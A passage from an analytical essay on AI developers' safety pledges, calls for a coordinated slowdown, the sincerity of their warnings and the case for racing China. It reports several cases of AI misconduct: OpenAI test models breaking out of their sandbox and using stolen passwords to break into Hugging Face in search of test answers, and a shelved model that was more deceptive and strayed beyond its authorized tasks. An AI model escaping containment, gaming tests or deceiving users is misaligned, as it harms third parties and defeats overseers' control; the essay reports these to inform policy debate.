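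Withdrawing the pledge openly was more honest than quietly weakening the policy. But a promise to pause matters only when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one before reaching the levels where it expected that difficulty, so the pledge will never face a real test. OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a careful rival has not faced one either.

The old policy had some success as an example to others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and governments in California, New York and the European Union later began to require similar frameworks. This is good evidence for the careful builder's claim that a leading company can raise standards. But Anthropic had been able to put its existing safeguards in place on its own, and it doubted that it could do the same with the next ones.

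In an appendix to its new policy, Anthropic still promises to slow down alone in two cases. The first is if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it could argue strongly that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer had a significant lead. The second is if all its competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is the race that people who make the careful-builder argument usually think they are in.

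Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The working test is whether a model could compress two years of progress into one. In an amended share filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Under the February policy, whether it then had to delay would depend largely on whether it believed it was clearly ahead.

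### From going alone to slowing together

On 4 June Anthropic published evidence that AI was already doing much of the work of building AI. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its systems in May. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Favaro and Clark warn that this overstates the real gain. They also describe an experiment on how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. A group of Claude agents closed 97 percent, using about $18,000 of computing. But humans had chosen the problem and decided how to score the results, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size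 models.

Favaro and Clark thought it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and they expected Anthropic to use it if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The press reported this more strongly, as a call for a pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, wrote that Anthropic was urging one across the industry.

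Favaro and Clark acknowledged that a pause would be hard to arrange. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. Someone would have to decide what starts a pause and what ends it. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. One laboratory could pause immediately, they admitted, but that "accomplishes much less", because it would change who was in front without starting the wider discussion the world needs.

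AI developers may be underestimating how likely others are to follow a leader that stops. The pause in recombinant DNA research before the Asilomar conference began when Paul Berg put off his own experiment. A leading AI company that stopped would at least prove that it believed its own warnings. But Anthropic would be risking most of its business, whereas Berg was risking a discovery, and its competitors would have strong reasons to take its customers instead of stopping too.

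That month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that the government regulate advanced AI like aircraft. Outside experts would have to test each powerful model for four dangers, including loss of control, and the government could block its release. He acknowledged that AI might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and need stricter rules, but he did not want to propose them before the evidence supported them.

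The evidence got worse in July, when two OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased research system, broke out of the closed environment in which the company was testing them. They reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw, then used stolen passwords and other weaknesses to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were searching for the answers to the test. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own test.

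The statement "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July. Its signatories said that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow AI development across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. A copy of the signatory list made that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

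The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate that the signatories were only about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. A much larger share of the best-known researchers signed. Mowshowitz also noted that Elon Musk's xAI, a leading developer that is now part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

The signatories did not agree to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune that those he had talked to "don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one later. The statement opens by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that this is not guaranteed. Nate Soares thought the wording far too soft. He replied that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilization is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent, and that if engineers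 disagreed this way about a bridge, it would close immediately. Mowshowitz agreed that the statement understated the danger, but thought the soft wording was necessary to get so many important people to sign. He is probably right, and the wording also let people sign without committing their employers to anything.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI said that "at some point in the future" the world might need to pace AI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, wrote that since nobody was willing to stop unilaterally, "to survive we must coordinate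 to slow down."

On 12 September Amodei called for a global slowdown in a 3,800-word essay, described in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). He told an interviewer that the exponential growth of AI was a "warning sign that we need to slow down" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026). Eight months earlier he had called a substantial slowdown untenable. Olson (2026) was unimpressed in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, and pointed to his admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

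OpenAI made the most specific proposal. On 30 November Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing their safeguards were adequate. The Next Web covered the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. In 2015 Altman had told Musk that AI was almost certainly unstoppable.

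Developers need a measure on which to base an agreed limit, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Models that predict better tend to be more capable. On 4 December Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on it would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward it for success. A company could then stay within the limit while making its models more powerful by other means. This would be bad for safety, because training by reward can go wrong. Kaplan's objection is serious, and any agreement would have to address it, though critics could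 suspect both companies of arguing over details to avoid slowing down.

Over the year, the proposed remedy changed from keeping chips away from autocracies to a slowdown that would bind everyone at the frontier. But Anthropic still offered to slow down only if others did, except when it had a clear lead. It had changed its mind about whether competitors could agree, and it was still free to continue until they did.

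### Is the talk of extinction marketing?

A simple explanation for the warnings is that they are good for business. A product that might end the world must be extraordinarily powerful, so warning about it also advertises it. Anthropic's evidence that AI is becoming dangerous, such as engineers producing eight times as much code, is the same evidence a salesman would give a company thinking of buying Claude.

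The timing supports this suspicion. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, only days before its June post. A writer in the Miami Herald also described the safety message and the pursuit of growth as following the same schedule.

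The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), proposed a test of sincerity. He argued that a developer that says the world should slow down, and has the best model, should make sure its own organization can't use that model. In June, Anthropic instead made its new models less helpful to people trying to build advanced AI systems, on the grounds that such models could speed up their own development. Meanwhile, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's own code. There may be good reasons to keep a dangerous ability from outsiders, but this rule also keeps it from competitors.

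Regulation can also help the companies that ask for it, since large firms can afford mandatory tests more easily than small ones. The cheapest competition for Anthropic's Claude comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Much of the industry signed a letter defending these models in July, but Anthropic did not. Willison notes that Amodei instead called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Amodei also said Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models. Even a coordinated slowdown would benefit whoever was ahead when it began, because the others would have to stop trying to catch up.

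The usual reply is that the fears are older than the companies. Shane Legg of DeepMind and Altman were both warning about the danger before they had anything to sell. Amodei writes that he was profoundly affected by a famous essay on the dangers of new technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, which he read when it came out in 2000. This history rules out the idea that somebody invented the danger to sell shares, but it doesn't show that nobody uses the danger that way, since people can sincerely hold a belief for decades and still welcome the profit it later brings.

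Better evidence that developers mean their warnings is that the warnings hurt their business. A company that wanted only to sell its product would do best if officials thought the product powerful but harmless. In 2026 the Trump administration decided that some models were powerful and dangerous. Anthropic had to suspend two of its best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Warnings of catastrophe make such restrictions more likely.

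The California and New York laws that Anthropic has supported exempt companies with less than $500 million a year in revenue, so they apply to Anthropic and its largest competitors. That also fits badly with the charge that Anthropic wants rules to crush small rivals. It does not answer the complaint about distillation, where Anthropic's commercial interest and its stated fear of authoritarian governments support the same position and outsiders can't tell which matters more.

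On the first day, 267 people signed "Pacing the Frontier" anonymously. They got no public credit, and some of them presumably thought that signing openly might harm them. Marketing doesn't explain why they signed, and it is a weak explanation of why people in the industry are afraid. It better explains when companies choose to voice that fear, and why they rarely favour remedies that would hurt them first.

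### What have developers given up?

Statements are weak evidence of sincerity, because a cynic can say the same things as a believer. Sacrifices are better evidence if a cynic would not make them.

Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September that he was resigning, having signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic (Huamani, 2026). He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, so he had been making AI more capable and not just studying its risks. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that he expected superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power. Nolan quotes him accusing the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

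He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. With Anthropic worth nearly $1 trillion, he may have given up a great deal of money.

Coxon's sacrifice is strong evidence that he meant what he said. It is also some evidence that others inside the companies who talk as he did are sincere, since he knew them and had heard the same arguments. But it is poor evidence that the companies themselves are sincere, because he resigned believing that they were not acting on the danger. Similarly, Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos showed that he had taken the original reason for the bomb seriously, and it made those who stayed look as if they had other reasons.

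OpenAI made its clearest sacrifice later that month, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks, according to the Reuters story *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

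OpenAI made a real sacrifice by shelving the agent while its competitors continued to release models. The claim that no company can slow down alone is therefore too strong. A company can hold back a finished product for some weeks and survive, as Anthropic did for longer with the first Claude in 2022. But a company with no fear of extinction might also have shelved OpenAI's agent, because an agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and after the Hugging Face break-in it would also have been a legal danger. OpenAI also continued development and released the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

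OpenAI has promised to pause if a model reaches "critical", the highest risk level in its safety policy. Several outside experts told Fortune that the models that broke into Hugging Face might have reached that level, which OpenAI has not confirmed. The company deactivated the research system and restricted access to it. According to Mowshowitz, Altman said on a podcast that OpenAI had at least partly halted its work to deal with such problems. Outsiders can't tell whether this was the promised pause or a smaller step, because OpenAI decides for itself whether its models have reached the critical level.

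Developers' fundraising and new models weigh against these acts. Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares on 26 October, six weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown. Two weeks later it released Claude Fable 5.2, which, according to the research group Epoch AI, set a record on an index that combines many tests of AI ability.

The share filing suggests that Anthropic's seven founders care more about directing the company than about getting rich from it. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, but they keep voting control even after giving the shares away. One would expect this of people who believe that whoever builds superintelligence will need good judgement, but also of people who like power.

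Fundraising and releases are weaker evidence of insincerity than they look. Anyone who believes the careful-builder argument thinks they must stay at the front, which takes chips, customers and a new model every few months. A sincere believer and an ambitious businessman would therefore do nearly all the same things. They would act differently when safety meant losing their position, for instance when a company had to give up a lead to do safety work or keep a promise to pause. Anthropic withdrew its promise before keeping it would have meant falling behind, and OpenAI lost some weeks by shelving a model. As far as outsiders can see, neither has yet had to choose between its safety standards and its place in the race.

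### Can sincere people be fooling themselves?

Yudkowsky and Soares think the heads of AI companies are deceiving themselves in the ordinary way that people do. Their explanation doesn't assume that anyone is lying or has calculated carefully. Someone who loves the work and has built a fortune and a circle of friends around it will look for reasons to think it justified, and will usually find some and sincerely believe them. The theory explains how a person can put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and still go on developing AI.

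If this is right, developers should tend to change their minds in ways that let them continue. Shortly before it might have had to pause, Anthropic decided that it could not do so alone. It decided that its tests were ambiguous when its models were beginning to pass them. Each decision had respectable reasons behind it, but those reasons don't rule out self-deception, which also produces respectable reasons.

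A November review by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, supports the same view. METR concluded that Anthropic's August report on the risks of its models understated how much AI was speeding up progress at the company. A company exaggerating its technology to impress investors would have overstated this effect. An understatement fits better with people who would rather not see how close they are to what they fear, although ordinary caution about uncertain data could also explain it.

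Amodei's change of mind about slowing down is some evidence against the theory. In January he thought slowing down was impossible, which was a more comfortable position because nobody could blame him for not doing it. When he said in September that the world should slow down, he invited everyone to ask why his company was still speeding up. A defender of the theory could answer that he still does not have to stop until others do, but the theory explains very little if every possible change of mind would confirm it.

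Developers' critics can deceive themselves too. Soares, for example, works at an institute whose reputation rests on the danger being extreme. Amodei makes a related complaint in his January essay, where he says that people who do not build AI every day badly misjudge how easily neat theories of its behaviour go wrong. He has a point, because researchers learned much of what they know about these systems by building them. But the people with the best evidence also have the strongest motives to misread it. Anthropic's February policy partly addresses this problem by requiring independent experts to review its risk reports in some circumstances, but it lets the company choose the reviewers.

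### When does sincerity matter?

None of this settles whether the argument for going on is good, because Amodei's competitors might race ahead or might be willing to stop, whatever his motives.

Sincerity matters most for promises about the future. Anthropic expects to slow down if others verifiably do. It gives up nothing until the others agree, so an insincere developer could make the same offer, and it would be a mistake to base policy on trusting the company. But an agreement with good verification wouldn't require much trust. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1987 to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, and each sent inspectors because it did not trust the other. Favaro and Clark cite this treaty as a sign that such checks are possible, but warn that the systems behind them took decades to build.

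The companies' own statements also weaken the argument, which each could make for years, that it had to continue because the others would. By December 2026 Anthropic had said it expected to slow if the others did, and OpenAI's leaders had proposed limits for all of them. If both mean it, neither can treat the other's progress as inevitable. They would still need a way to check on each other, and possibly a change in the law. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, pointed out that an agreement to slow down may conflict with antitrust rules, which forbid many kinds of deals between rival companies. Governments could remove that obstacle fairly easily if they wanted to.

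If companies like these could agree, the case for racing would depend on developers outside the agreement. In the United States that could mean xAI. But in January Amodei said that even a pact among all the companies in the democracies would fail because of authoritarian countries, above all China.

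## How does the danger of AI become a case for outpacing China?

By the time Amodei said that authoritarian countries would not stop, people in Washington had been hearing this for a year and a half. The claim's best-known advocate was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about the coming decade of AI, in June 2024. According to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he thought perhaps a few hundred people in the world understood what was about to happen, and that American companies would leak the key secrets of AGI to the Chinese Communist Party within one to two years. Axios also noted that he invests in AI.

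### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner's chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail* in *Situational Awareness*, begins with military power. He expected superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists, who could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compared the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a 20- to 30-year technological lead destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead, and Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might give as large an advantage. It might even defeat nuclear deterrence, since swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch and better sensors could find hidden submarines.

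China was behind in 2024, but Aschenbrenner thought it could catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing from its laboratories. In the previous decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he thought American laboratories were so poorly secured that Chinese spies could easily take their methods. He admitted he did not know what China's leaders intended, but he wanted America to assume a full-scale Chinese effort, as Frisch and Peierls had wanted Britain to do about Germany in 1940.

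He also took the danger from the technology itself seriously. He thought developers might need to stop for six months at a critical moment to make sure they could control their systems, and they couldn't do that without losing their lead if a rival was only two months behind. With a two-year lead, America could use some of that time to work on safety. It could then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs if China accepted rules on safety and on the spread of the technology.

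Aschenbrenner considered a treaty before that point "fanciful". A government that believed in AGI enough to fear it would also believe that a few months' lead could be decisive, so it would be tempted to cheat and would expect others to do the same. He contrasted this with the arms control of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so that neither could gain much by secretly building more.

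The case for outpacing China combines the rival argument with the careful-builder argument. It holds that the leader needs time for safety because AI could kill everyone, and that China must not be the one to lead, since AI could make a dictatorship permanent.

### The argument in Washington

Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reached the same conclusion with far less argument. The first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members approved, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted long-term contracts for AI and data centre companies, and a "DX rating" for the equipment they need, which would oblige suppliers to fill those orders before others.

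The recommendation defines AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, but it does not mention that such a system might be hard to control. It also offers little evidence that China is trying to build one. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission as saying the two countries are "neck and neck", but the commission was referring to critical and emerging technologies in general. The journalist Garrison Lovely called the evidence "threadbare" in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published the day the report came out.

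Congress did not set up the programme, but AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) lists other steps that followed within weeks. The Biden administration tightened export controls on chips and models, and ordered federal agencies to speed up the building of AI infrastructure. The day after President Trump took office, he endorsed Stargate, a private plan to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in data centres. The original Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money. Axios (2025) described broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, at a time when neither Trump nor Congress intended to regulate AI much.

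The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) made winning the AI race the official goal. It opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It calls for fewer regulations and faster construction, under the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!", and compares the contest to the space race. The comparison is odd if AI is dangerous, because losing the race to the Moon did not harm the Soviet Union.

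The plan does address some risks. The White House promised research on understanding and controlling AI, government tests of advanced models for national security risks, and more work on biosecurity. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* notes that one reason for the research was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in high-stakes national security work, though this is a concern about reliability. A commentator in Insurance Journal (2025) complained that the plan did not address how AGI and superintelligence would make AI harder to understand.

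This table shows that the danger of AI became a smaller part of the argument as the argument moved from Aschenbrenner's essay into policy. The last row gives Trump's position in September 2026.

| Source | Is the technology itself dangerous? | Why must America be first? | What is the lead for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Yes, extremely | A dictatorship could rule permanently | Safety work, then a deal with rivals |
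| The commission, November 2024 | No mention in the recommendation | American leadership | No mention |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | Partly, through misuse and unpredictable systems | Standards, wealth and military power | Dominance |
| Trump, September 2026 | No, the danger is a hoax | The winner of AI wins overall | Staying ahead of China |

Racing is easier to justify for people who think AI can't escape human control. They need only point to a rival and a prize, while people who think it might escape have to show that racing removes more danger than it adds. But if AI can't escape, there is no reason to use the lead to work on safety, and that use of the lead was why Aschenbrenner thought a safety-minded person should want it.

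### A hoax, and still a race

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown, partly because he feared that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. The next day, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. Trump replied that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026)). He accepted the need for some regulation but gave no details, and suggested that winning would itself help with the risks.

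By Monday Trump had stopped conceding even that. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes a series of posts in which he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". He wrote that only China was happy about the conspiracy against AI and data centres, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for advanced AI. According to The Jerusalem Post's *'China, Democrats hoax': Donald Trump dismisses fears over AI*, he told Huang that China and politicians were pushing these fears. Aschenbrenner treats the Chinese threat as a reason to hurry while still taking AI's danger seriously, whereas Trump treats it as a reason to disbelieve anyone who mentions the danger.

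Trump's government had not always treated the danger as a hoax. It had restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that year, and Trump had signed an order on AI oversight in June, more than 16 months after revoking Biden's. In the same posts, he took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

American policy softened somewhat in the autumn. On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. Early in November he said that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave America far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*. At the beginning of December, then,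 American policy was that AI had risks to manage, but only in ways that would let the country keep its lead.

For years, the companies had said that they could not slow down because of China. Some of their leaders had since changed their minds, but the government continued to make the argument. Altman wrote that weekend in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked the government for help with international coordination.

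Aschenbrenner's plan assumed that the United States would want a safety regime if it won the race. Rendall and colleagues doubt this, since the administration has announced that it wants dominance and has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. They also cite the government's attempt in early 2025 to dismiss all its probationary employees, who included most of the federal staff working on AI.

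### The best case for speed

A good case for speed can start from the fear that an authoritarian state with superintelligence could make its rule permanent, without relying on Trump's view of the risks. Dictatorships have usually ended because soldiers mutinied, officials plotted or crowds filled the streets. *Situational Awareness* describes how superintelligence might remove each of these threats. Robots that always obey could replace the police and the army, and AI could watch every citizen for signs of dissent. If such a regime also dominated the rest of the world, no outside power could end it. This would be an existential risk even if nobody died, so people who fear extinction can't dismiss it as an ordinary worry about national power.

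Aschenbrenner argued for an American lead without claiming that American values are correct. He wrote that he believes in democracy because he does not know which values are right, and that societies need to be able to discover their mistakes and change course. This reasoning also counts against an American monopoly, because a president with a perfectly obedient robot army could make American mistakes permanent. It supports preventing anyone from having that much power, and it favours an American lead only if America would give up part of the power it had won.

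The second reason for speed is the use of a lead to buy time. Suppose that a country leads by *L* months, needs *s* months of delay to make its system safe, and must still be *m* months ahead afterwards to keep its advantage. It can afford the delay only if

*L* ≥ *s* + *m*

With Aschenbrenner's lead of 24 months, the leader would still be 18 months ahead after a 6-month delay for safety work, but the same delay would put it 4 months behind if its lead were only 2 months. The best Chinese models are now some months behind the best American ones, so on his own figures the American lead is probably too short to allow the safety work that was supposed to justify it.

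A supporter of Aschenbrenner's plan would answer that America should lengthen its lead. But building faster lengthens the lead only if China doesn't speed up too, and a country that copies its rival speeds up whenever the rival does. Keeping secrets and restricting chip exports lengthen a lead more reliably, and Aschenbrenner thought securing the laboratories was the most urgent task. The administration says it agrees, and in the official summary of *America's AI Action Plan* it promises to stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment." Yet it has also repeatedly loosened its chip controls and allowed Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200 chip under certain conditions. These sales may be good for business, but they undermine the strategy of using a lead to gain time.

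The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a different argument in an essay for a 2025 RAND collection titled *Racing toward clarity*. She argues that reaching advanced AI sooner could make relations between the great powers more stable, because it would end the uncertainty about what the technology can do. The argument has some force, since governments that do not know what a rival's AI will be capable of tend to prepare for the worst, and a long pause would prolong that uncertainty. If AGI turned out to be powerful but not decisive, rival governments could become less fearful.

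AI might also turn out to be decisive, in which case the uncertainty would end only when it became clear that one side was about to dominate the other. A threatened state has most reason to attack at that point. Rivals also can't learn how good a system is just from the fact that it has been built. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way analysts count planes or missiles, and that current ways of measuring its abilities are imprecise. Satellite photographs ended the fear of a missile gap, which building more American missiles could not have done. If uncertainty is the problem, better ways to inspect and measure AI would address it more directly than building it faster.

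### Deterrence instead of a crash programme

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) accepts nearly all of Aschenbrenner's beliefs about the stakes but rejects the race. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI and now leads AI at Meta. They argue that a great power would try to sabotage a rival's project to build a system that could dominate it, perhaps first by spying and hidden cyberattacks on the model's training, and as a last resort by bombing the data centres.

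"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which each state refrains from a sprint to superintelligence because it expects the others to wreck the attempt. A crash programme would then be a poor idea, since it would be too large to hide and would invite an attack. The paper combines deterrence with keeping advanced chips and models away from terrorists and other dangerous groups, and with economic and military competition, such as making more chips at home. It also recommends that states make the standoff more stable by agreeing on what would trigger retaliation and by building data centres far from cities.

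If this proposal is right, superintelligence is not inevitable, because each great power could stop the others from building it. The proposal also requires less trust than a treaty, since a state that doubts its rival's promises can still threaten the rival's data centres. And it accounts for the pressure that racing puts on judgement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that frightened officials might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind.

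The threats may not be credible. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a project, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. Officials may also regard superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act. They would have trouble saying what counts as a sprint, which is much harder to recognise than a missile launch because a company could make the critical advance in an ordinary data centre by improving its software.

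If officials did believe the threat, they might act too soon. AI Frontiers, restating the case in *The Manhattan Trap*, suggests that Chinese leaders might try a limited strike on American data centres or chip factories, hoping to stay below the threshold for nuclear retaliation. The danger is greater because Taiwan, which China claims, produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. The proposal works best if leaders on both sides are alarmed enough to deter each other but calm enough not to strike on a false alarm. The Cold War superpowers mostly managed this, but they understood their weapons much better.

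### Is China racing to superintelligence?

All these arguments for an American race rely on assumptions about China. China plainly competes hard in AI, but whether its government is trying to reach superintelligence first is a separate question, and the evidence on it is different.

Chinese AI policy is mainly about applying the technology. Kyle Chan, a researcher who studies Chinese technology, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to boost many industries and services. Chan (2026) explained in *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge* that both the national AI plan of 2017 and the newer "AI Plus" initiative aim to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, research, education and government. His testimony carries some weight because he gave it at a hearing on Chinese theft of American technology, where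 he could easily have told the committee what it expected to hear.

However, a country that was behind and short of chips might emphasise practical uses because it had no better option. The 2017 plan also aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition" (RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026)). Neither statement mentions superintelligence, but a government that sees AI as a global competition could quickly start pursuing it.

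Some Chinese companies already describe AGI or superintelligence as a goal. The founder of DeepSeek, a laboratory that surprised American investors with a cheap and capable model in January 2025, has long described AGI as its purpose. In September 2025 the chief executive of Alibaba set out a path to artificial superintelligence. NBC News reported soon afterwards that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, in an article that Rendall and colleagues cite as a possible exception to their view. But Alibaba pledged only 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, over three years, while the four biggest American spenders planned to invest more than $300 billion in 2025 alone.

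The chip shortage is one reason that Chinese companies trail. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that Huawei's best AI chip gave two to three times less performance for the money than Nvidia's. He did not think this would stop China from competing, since chips are only part of the cost of a data centre and China can build power stations quickly. Relaxing American export controls, such as by allowing the sale of H200s, eases the shortage.

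Even so, the gap between Chinese and American models is small. In July 2025 Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security wrote in its *Noteworthy* that Chinese open-weight models were ahead of American ones in both ability and use. They still are. On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* The strongest closed American models remain some months ahead, although Alibaba claims that Qwen4-Max, launched in November, rivals them.

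Moonshot published the weights of its best model on 4 November, so anyone, including the American government, can download it. A state that believed its laboratories were close to a decisive weapon would be foolish to allow this. During the Second World War, Germany's open physics journals were a similar clue that it did not believe it was close to such a weapon. Rendall and colleagues observe more generally that AI still lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, but American companies also withhold weights to protect their sales. If Beijing ordered the leading laboratories to stop publishing, that would be much stronger evidence of a race.

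Moonshot also removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web. The removal counts against the assumption that Chinese developers would take any risk to get ahead, though it involves only one company and one kind of danger, and someone with the published weights could try to restore the skill.

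On this evidence, China is a strong competitor that follows the leaders closely, and its government has not visibly begun a race to superintelligence. It could begin one within months if it chose to, and outsiders might not notice at first, as happened with the Soviet biological weapons programme, which stayed hidden for twenty years.

### Was the race talked into being?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, concludes in *The most dangerous fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." He thinks some of them believe the story and others may be exaggerating the threat deliberately.

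Telling this story brought rewards. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, describes how technology companies used the Chinese threat to seek military partnerships and lighter regulation. According to Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who is quoted in the article, it is an "open secret" in Washington that anyone can get a proposal done by attaching the word China to it. The article acknowledges that some who tell the story have legitimate concerns. Rendall and colleagues see a resemblance to earlier arms races, in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated what the enemy was doing. The Air Force's estimates of Soviet missiles in the 1950s fit that description well.

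This explains why Washington believed the story so readily, but people with something to gain are sometimes right. Lewis Strauss wanted the hydrogen bomb, and he was right that the Soviets were working on one. The best evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh comes from China. Alibaba's chief executive was not repeating an American talking point for an American audience, and the gap between American and Chinese models is in fact small, although lobbyists exaggerate what that means.

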